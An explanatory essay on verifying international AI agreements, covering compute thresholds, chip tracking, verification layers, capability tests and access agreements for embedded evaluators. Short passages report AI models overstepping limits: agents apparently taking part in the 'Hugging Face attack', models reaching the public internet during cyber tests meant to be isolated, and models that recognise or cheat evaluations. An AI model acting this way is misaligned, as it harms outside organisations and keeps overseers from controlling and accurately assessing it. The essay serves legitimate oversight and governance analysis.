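A compute limit has the same weakness as the launcher count, because developers can get more capability from each operation. The type rule has no obvious AI equivalent. A missile with several warheads needs flight tests that the other side can watch, whereas a developer can test a model entirely inside its own data centre. A silo also stays in place for decades, while a training run ends after a few months and leaves only records and a file of weights that anyone with access can copy.

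### The MIRI draft: limits on training and on clusters

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability. The drafters write that they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They therefore use compute as a proxy.

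| What the draft limits | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Above 10^22 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, with all code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
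| Chip clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

The draft also sets a rule for number formats, which can change an estimate by a factor of two. It counts operations in the format used or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever figure is higher.

The cluster rule makes the training limits easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Inspectors who find a larger undeclared cluster don't have to prove what the chips were doing, because the cluster itself is a violation, as with the launcher count. Satellites can't detect clusters this small, so the draft relies on sales records, compulsory registers, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Each state would have 120 days to find and register its clusters.

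The limit on further training is harder to enforce. The same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved some models with a fraction of the original training compute, so a group could break this limit with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

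To avoid arguments about intent, the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The EU's compute threshold also creates a presumption, but a provider can rebut it with evidence about its model's capabilities, which the draft's definition does not allow.

The drafters assume that world leaders will come to see superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival, and admit that the political will does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and working up to the full treaty. Their limit is also below the training compute of models already in wide use, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They point out that earlier treaties also required cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its parties scrap dozens of capital ships, and START I made the two superpowers phase out more than four thousand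 warheads each. But no treaty can recall model weights that have already been published, whereas governments can count the ships that are scrapped.

The drafters concede that a state that abandoned the treaty could start a large training run quickly, because the draft lets states keep their chips. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other states a decade's warning, but it would also end the permitted uses of AI that make the treaty easier to accept.

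### Plan A: tracking nearly every chip

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a contributor to the scenario, describes their agreement. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. They then jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, and pause in the mid-2030s when models are about as able as the best human experts.

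The project estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, so the other 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100 and one state held them all, they could perform roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about 900 times MIRI's limit. The same tracking accuracy would therefore be too low to enforce the MIRI treaty, but it may be enough for Plan A, which only needs to keep a cheater far behind the monitored projects.

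Even 98.5% looks ambitious because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China up to the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. American officials who compared a Chinese declaration with Nvidia's sales records would start with an uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents. China could resolve much of this uncertainty by declaring the smuggled chips, but the Americans would struggle to tell whether it had declared them all.

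Plan A therefore sets a time limit. Alexander writes that, by the project's calculations, a state that had hidden 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He also notes that such agreements can be short-lived. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter speaking for the project estimated a chance of about 10% that a covert project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about 50% that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by then. By the project's own estimates, the agreement is more likely to fail for political reasons than because of secret cheating.

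Critics of Plan A focus on its politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. He argues that shared fear is not enough to produce a deal. Plan A would appeal to China because it gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which is also why Washington is likely to refuse it. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Mowshowitz records a similar objection, that China might accept equality but not permanent second place. He replies that many deals looked impossible until a crisis made them urgent.

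Friedman also disputes that verification can replace trust, because each state would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. He says that, by the project's own assessment, work on several essential systems has not started or is behind schedule.

Another objection is to how the agreement would be enforced. Plan A puts some of each country's data centres within the other's reach, for instance Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that a state that cheats can lose its chips. *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal* points out that this would let either country cripple the other's economy, including for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The more an economy depended on AI, the greater the damage would be. Friedman adds that vulnerable sites could encourage a state to strike first during a false alarm.

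### Six layers of verification

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* examines how states could verify any rule on large-scale AI, and does not propose a particular limit. States would have to confirm that declared work was as described, that known data centres did no other work, and that nobody had hidden chips. The paper describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence on these points.

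| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that a state may not trust |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Use measurements such as power to check whether declared work accounts for all activity | Probably needs separate, trusted clusters for the analysis |
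| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward people who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence | Use agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

States could use the last three now, though nobody knows how well they would work. According to the paper, states could probably circumvent the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The paper is a RAND working paper, published before formal peer review.

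Several layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of the last three has a 30% chance of exposing a secret run. If they are independent, the run has a 34% chance (0.7^3) of escaping all three. But a government that staffs the project only with loyal people and keeps them isolated weakens all three at once, and the run's chance of escaping could be close to 70%. A regime that relied on people alone would therefore be much weaker than one with the same number of independent layers.

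The paper also challenges the idea that compute is much easier to verify than capability. Under either kind of rule, inspectors must establish which models, data and code a state used, and can then run the tests they want. If the technical layers worked, a state could confirm a rival's test scores almost as easily as its compute totals, at least for declared models. The scores would still be harder to interpret, since a correct score can underestimate what a model can do. The layers cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not enforce MIRI's 16-chip rule.

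Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also think states could eventually verify some agreements on AI. They are much more doubtful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, which they expect to face severe political obstacles. To verify a limit on what an autonomous drone may do, inspectors would have to examine its software, which few armed forces would allow. Harack and colleagues think near-term research and policy changes could reduce the cost and security risk of later agreements. Alexander expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one or two years, while the longest estimate, for rules on data-centre calculations, is five years.

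### Proving that a rival crossed a capability line

Other proposals would limit what models can do. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The RAND paper gives the example of a rule requiring states to test models for help with weapons of mass destruction before deploying them widely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that a treaty might require models to score below a limit on tests of AI research ability.

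Suppose a treaty forbids models that can attack defended networks by themselves, and the United States believes a Chinese laboratory has one. American evaluators could test the model if it were published, but a government that deliberately broke the treaty would keep it secret. The United States would then have to ask for access, and China could refuse or provide a weaker version.

A treaty could make refusal itself a violation, as the RAND paper suggests. Refusal would then establish a breach, but it would not show what the model can do. The United States might have obtained test results through espionage, but publishing them could expose the source. An attack on a real network might not reveal which model was behind it. OpenAI admitted that its agents probably played a role in the Hugging Face attack, but a government that had secretly broken a treaty would have strong reason to stay silent.

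A state complying with a capability limit would have trouble proving it, even if it opened every declared model to testing, because, as Scher notes, evaluators can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Under a compute limit, inspectors could in principle confirm that a declared cluster complied by accounting for its chip-hours, but they couldn't easily rule out a hidden model under either kind of limit.

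Capability thresholds also take effect late. Once a model has crossed one, its owner can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than training required. MIRI's draft agreement aims to stop development before this point because governments would otherwise have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

Capability tests can still help enforce limits on compute and research. If those limits were working, new models should not be much more capable than earlier ones, so an unexplained improvement would suggest that someone had broken a rule. Scher considers this evidence useful only as a reason to investigate, because researchers can't yet predict capability well from compute and other inputs, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The tests also require access to the model.

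### Why some proposals restrict research too

A compute limit leaves states free to improve their algorithms and data. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as the MIRI drafters assume, the largest harmless cluster shrinks at the same rate, so the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip within about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at that rate. Their treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify, such as work on training across many small sites.

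Research leaves few physical traces. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would exempt a cluster of that size from monitoring. But inspectors would have two advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers need larger clusters to find the good ones. And only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models.

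Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban. Eight are meant to uncover secret projects, twelve apply to declared organisations such as today's AI companies, five check the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For secret projects, he puts most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. For declared organisations, he favours automated checks, in which software would read a company's code and its models' conversations and alert a person only if it found signs of forbidden research.

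Reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters is one of the more promising mechanisms. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on eight chips, but would need far more chips to train a large model with it. If inspectors see an unfamiliar method in the training code on a large declared cluster, they have evidence that someone did forbidden research. The MIRI draft includes such a check, because it allows runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. A state with a large hidden data centre would escape this check, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

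The precedents for other mechanisms seem weaker in practice than on paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. Polygraph tests are compulsory at the CIA, but scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening staff.

The strongest effect of a ban might come from the law itself. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% the computation needed for a given capability would take about 21 years to fall tenfold, compared with two years when it falls threefold a year. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people most willing to break the law might be unusually capable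 and AI systems could do part of their work. Once AI can do this research without human experts, a secret project needs only chips and a suitable model, and most mechanisms that rely on watching people stop being useful.

Scher warns that governments could also use the tools of a research ban for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. The AI Futures Project prefers to make research public, so that neither government nor any company can secretly gain from a discovery. A commenter on its launch post objected that this does too little to stop someone from finding and publishing an algorithm that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. A project member replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

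Secrecy shared by two governments might not work either. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were both present in the laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The deal would survive only if both feared the technology enough not to use it even when they could do so undetected.

### Talks between the United States and China

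After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. The different names may reflect different aims. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), published from testimony to Congress in April, describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in applying AI across the economy than in building artificial general intelligence. If this is right, a limit on the largest training runs would interfere relatively little with China's plans, but China would also have less reason to admit foreign inspectors to prevent superintelligence.

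An incident channel requires little verification, because each government decides what to report. War on the Rocks considers a more demanding arrangement, in which each country declares any training run above a set amount of compute and lets the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. The arrangement suits states that don't expect a small lead to become permanent, because a government that thinks it is about to gain a lasting advantage would have little reason to give its rival notice.

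Friedman also favours modest first steps, including reciprocal notifications, limited access to declared civilian clusters and joint evaluations of a few catastrophic capabilities. Advance notifications would have to be based on compute, because there would not yet be a model to test.

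## How can compute screens be paired with evaluations?

Other parties who receive advance notice of a training run learn that a new model is coming, but not what it will be able to do. A paired design uses the notice to arrange a capability evaluation. The compute screen identifies the developer or site, and the evaluation results determine which obligations apply. Heim and Koessler recommend this order because a first filter has to be cheap and available early, and evaluations are neither. They want regulators to use the screen to identify models that might be dangerous and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks.

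*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold, and of their developers' information security and governance. The network could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. The thresholds in the proposals the paper reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so there is little agreement on which models to audit.

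### Five steps from chips to obligations

The EU AI Act comes closest to a paired design because it combines a compute presumption with a power to evaluate models. However, the presumption triggers the Act's additional duties without requiring an evaluation first. In the full sequence below, the last column is a proposal, not existing law.

| Step | Evidence | Who holds it | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
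| 1. Compute identifies a developer or site | Chip sales, cloud bills, electricity use, satellite images | Sellers, cloud companies, utilities, satellite operators | A domestic regulator orders the records; a foreign government requests an inspection |
| 2. The developer declares its runs | Planned and final training compute, dates, location | The developer | The regulator works out the most the site could have done and presumes that the run reached it |
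| 3. An access agreement opens the model | The terms, and a log of what evaluators requested | Both sides | The model carries the obligations of a dangerous one until someone tests it |
| 4. Evaluators test the model | Answers, transcripts, results of fine-tuning | The evaluators, often on the developer's machines | The report lists what the developer withheld, and the finding allows for it |
| 5. The finding decides the obligations | The evaluators' report | The regulator or treaty body | Fines or a sales ban at home; between states, loss of the agreement's benefits |

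The compute screen should err towards inclusion. A developer selected by mistake loses only the time it takes to show its records, but one that the screen misses may never be tested. If a site is serving customers, its owner can show this with contracts or workload records and then leave the process.

If a company declares a large training run before it starts, both sides can negotiate access during the months of training. Evaluators could then test the first useful checkpoint. If negotiations began only once someone suspected a dangerous ability, the company might already be using the model.

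Finally, the law has to specify what duties follow from a test result. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that passing a test for a dangerous ability does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, although a model that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would first identify evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and then design practical tests based on it.

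The first half of his argument holds only if the evaluators tried hard to elicit the ability. The second half suggests testing in two stages. A model that scored high enough on a cheap question test would need stronger protection for its weights. It would then go through an expensive trial, and the result would determine whether the developer could release it.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, ten models have a dangerous capability, and eight of them are above the compute screen. Evaluators find the capability in 90% of the models that have it if they get full access, and in 50% if they get weak access.

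models found = dangerous models × share above the screen × share that evaluation finds

| Design | Calculation | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| Weak access | 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 4 |
| Full access | 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Perfect evaluation | 10 × 0.8 × 1 | 8 |
| Full access, plus other routes that find 30% of models below the screen | 7.2 + 2 × 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Lower screen that covers nine of the ten, weak access | 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 4.5 |

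Evaluators find 3.2 more models with full access than with weak access, and perfecting the tests after that adds only another 0.8. Better tests cannot raise the total above eight, because the evaluators never see the other two models.

Lowering the screen can select more of the dangerous models, but evaluators may find fewer of them if testing capacity stays the same. Suppose the original screen selects 20 models, about as many as the EU's evaluation unit could fully test in a year on the earlier estimate. A lower screen might select 60 models, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. If the evaluators then had time only for brief tests that find half of the dangerous models tested, they would find 4.5 instead of 7.2.

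Regulators could use other evidence to identify the two models below the compute screen. If the developers publish the weights, government institutes can test the models without the developers' permission. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would catch a small model once it became popular. The law could also require every developer, however much compute it uses, to report any listed capability it finds in its own tests. This would depend on developers being honest and on employees being willing to report a breach.

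Incidents can also lead investigators to a model of any size. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and OpenAI's models are large. But a case of this kind doesn't depend on a compute figure, though it comes after the harm.

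### Whether refusal should count against the developer

Suppose the developers of four of the eight dangerous models above the screen refuse access, as do the developers of three of the 12 harmless ones. If refusal has no consequences, evaluators with full access to the remaining models find 3.6 dangerous ones on average, and developers who suspect their models are dangerous have a reason to refuse. If the regulator instead treats every untested model as dangerous, the obligations cover an average of 7.6 of the eight dangerous models, but also the three harmless ones whose developers refused.

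In this example, 57% of the refusing developers have a dangerous model, compared with 40% of all those above the screen, so refusal is some evidence of danger but far from proof. A developer may object that a request exceeds what the trigger requires, or that the evaluator's security is poor. The regulator should not record a refusal as a finding that the model has the capability, but it can impose the obligations as a precaution and lift them after a satisfactory test. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute if the regulator can later remove them. Miotti and Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, go further by requiring developers to supply positive evidence of safety.

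Incomplete cooperation can be harder to notice than an outright refusal. After the Hugging Face attack, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Such gaps can distort a finding even when the developer acts in good faith.

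An access agreement can reduce this problem by requiring a log of every request and the developer's answer. The regulator can also base the consequence on which kind of access is missing. If a developer refuses to let evaluators fine-tune its model, for example, the regulator could assume that fine-tuning would have raised the score by the largest amount seen in comparable models.

### Agreements already in use

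The US and UK government institutes already carry out the fourth step for some models. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and several private evaluators, and had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. But these arrangements are voluntary, and neither institute could order a developer to give it access to a model.

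Private evaluators have recently gained deeper access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive this access.

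According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

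OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give the terms for Apollo, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

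| Arrangement | People or time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; relevant code, data and checkpoints; staff selected by OpenAI | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
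| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected evaluations and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

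Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the evaluators and chooses which staff they can interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to broader access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

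These pilots would not yet serve as the fourth step of a paired design. OpenAI's pilots mostly cover alignment (whether a model follows its developer's intentions) and safeguards, so they may reveal little about whether a model could, for instance, help make a weapon. The companies also volunteered rather than being selected by a compute screen, and a developer that stays out faces no penalty.

### What an access agreement has to settle

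An agreement on scope identifies the models, the capabilities in question and the records that evaluators can see. Evaluators can miss the problem if the scope is narrow, but a broad scope makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation. One solution is to fix the capability in advance but let evaluators choose how to look for it. OpenAI's agreement with METR takes this form, with OpenAI selecting the training run and METR setting its own priorities within it. Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

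Timing covers when access starts, how long it lasts and when the evaluators can publish. Six weeks may be enough to review existing tests, but a capability trigger also needs a rule for new versions. Otherwise the developer could update the model the day after the evaluators leave. If the regulator will use the finding to decide whether the developer can release the model, it needs the finding before release.

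Evaluators with deep access become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent its credits, and that in May others probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The model under test can also cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its models accessed the public internet during cyber tests run by AISI and by the security company Irregular. AISI allowed internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions, but Irregular meant to isolate its tests. An agreement therefore has to settle who watches the model, who can stop a test, and who is liable if the model damages another organisation's systems.

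Confidentiality and publication have caused the most open disagreement. People who spoke to Reuters said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Proposals included having staff observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

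Redactions can remove evidence that a reader needs. In November, in work separate from the embedding, METR reported that Anthropic's AI development had roughly doubled in speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could help others speed up too. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk.

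If a legal trigger depends on an evaluation, the regulator has to see the full report, even if the public can't. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management but is not a public authority. OpenAI also has the right to keep results on internal-only models out of Transluce's public report, which would be a serious gap in a legal trigger unless the regulator received those results.

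How evaluators are funded affects their independence. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it. However, it pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and facilities. A regulator could instead charge a fee to every developer above the compute screen and use the money to pay evaluators the regulator chooses.

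Even unpaid evaluators depend on developers for future access. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Employees may also hesitate to help. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Private interviews, legal protection for staff, and a right of access that does not depend on an invitation back from the developer would help.

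### Testing a rival's model

Between states, the access agreement also has to protect military and commercial secrets. One model is "managed access" under the Chemical Weapons Convention. When inspectors arrive at a site after another state's accusation, the inspected state can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, and ask inspectors to enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has kept closed is unrelated to chemical weapons. It is also normally expected to accept an observer from the accusing state, and the final report records any refusal.

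Most of these measures have a counterpart for AI. Inspectors could learn only whether a model reached an agreed score, much as a sample test can be limited to listed chemicals. The host could hide the architecture and let inspectors pick the checkpoints to test. If it refused to let foreigners fine-tune the model, it could offer to have its own staff do it while the inspectors watched.

Delay is a greater problem for AI. The Convention lets the inspected state wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before admitting them to the site. Chemical traces may survive that long, but a laboratory could copy its weights elsewhere and delete the originals in an afternoon. The state would have to commit to a cryptographic fingerprint of each declared model in advance, and inspectors would still be unable to test a model it had never declared. No state has ever requested one of these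 challenge inspections, so managed access has not been tested in response to a real accusation.

Each possible tester has a drawback:

- The rival's own experts know best which abilities they fear, but they would also learn the most from the model.
- The host country's institute could keep the secrets, but the rival would have little reason to believe its scores.
- Experts from other countries would be a compromise if both sides accepted them as neutral. Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on the list and might regard most of these as American allies.
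- Software in a jointly controlled facility could run the test with nobody reading the answers, but somebody has to investigate if the model cheats.

A test reveals less sensitive information than an embedded evaluation. Someone who studies training code and data, as Apollo will at OpenAI, could learn how to build a similar model. A tester who only sends questions and reads the answers doesn't see the code or data. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, which suggests that evaluators can do a good deal without it. A test of 500 questions with 1,024-token answers produces about half a million tokens, while training uses trillions. Those answers would be a poor basis for copying the whole model, though a few describing a new kind of cyber attack could be valuable.

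The most plausible arrangement is probably for a team from countries that both sides accept to test the model on the host's machines, using questions from both sides, and report only whether it passed. The rival would gain some assurance about the declared model, but would have to trust the team's judgement on how hard it had tried to elicit the ability.

### Efficient developers and withdrawn agreements

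Critics object that compute thresholds favour efficient developers, who may build dangerous models without having to test them. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With such improvements, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, might perform like one trained with up to 4 × 10^25.

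Regulators can use a compute screen to decide whom to test first without exempting anyone else. They can adjust the threshold as methods improve, which Heim and Koessler think might be necessary every couple of months. They could also count the compute used to train a base model towards any model derived from it, so that a developer could not avoid the screen by fine-tuning someone else's large model. A developer that trains an efficient model from scratch would still fall below the threshold. The objection therefore holds against a compute screen used alone, but is weaker against one backed by public tests, incident reports and whistleblowers.

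The other objection is that developers and states can withdraw from access agreements that become inconvenient. A developer can also weaken its commitment without withdrawing, as critics accuse OpenAI of doing between September and November. Domestic law can make access compulsory. The paired design also discourages withdrawal if a developer that ends access again faces the obligations for untested models. Evaluators should be able to keep their records after an agreement ends, so that what they have learned is not lost.

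No such fallback applies to a state that leaves a treaty. A member can withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. A longer notice period would help only if inspections continued during it. Notice would at least warn the state's rivals, who would know from its declarations how much computing it had and from past tests how capable its declared models were.
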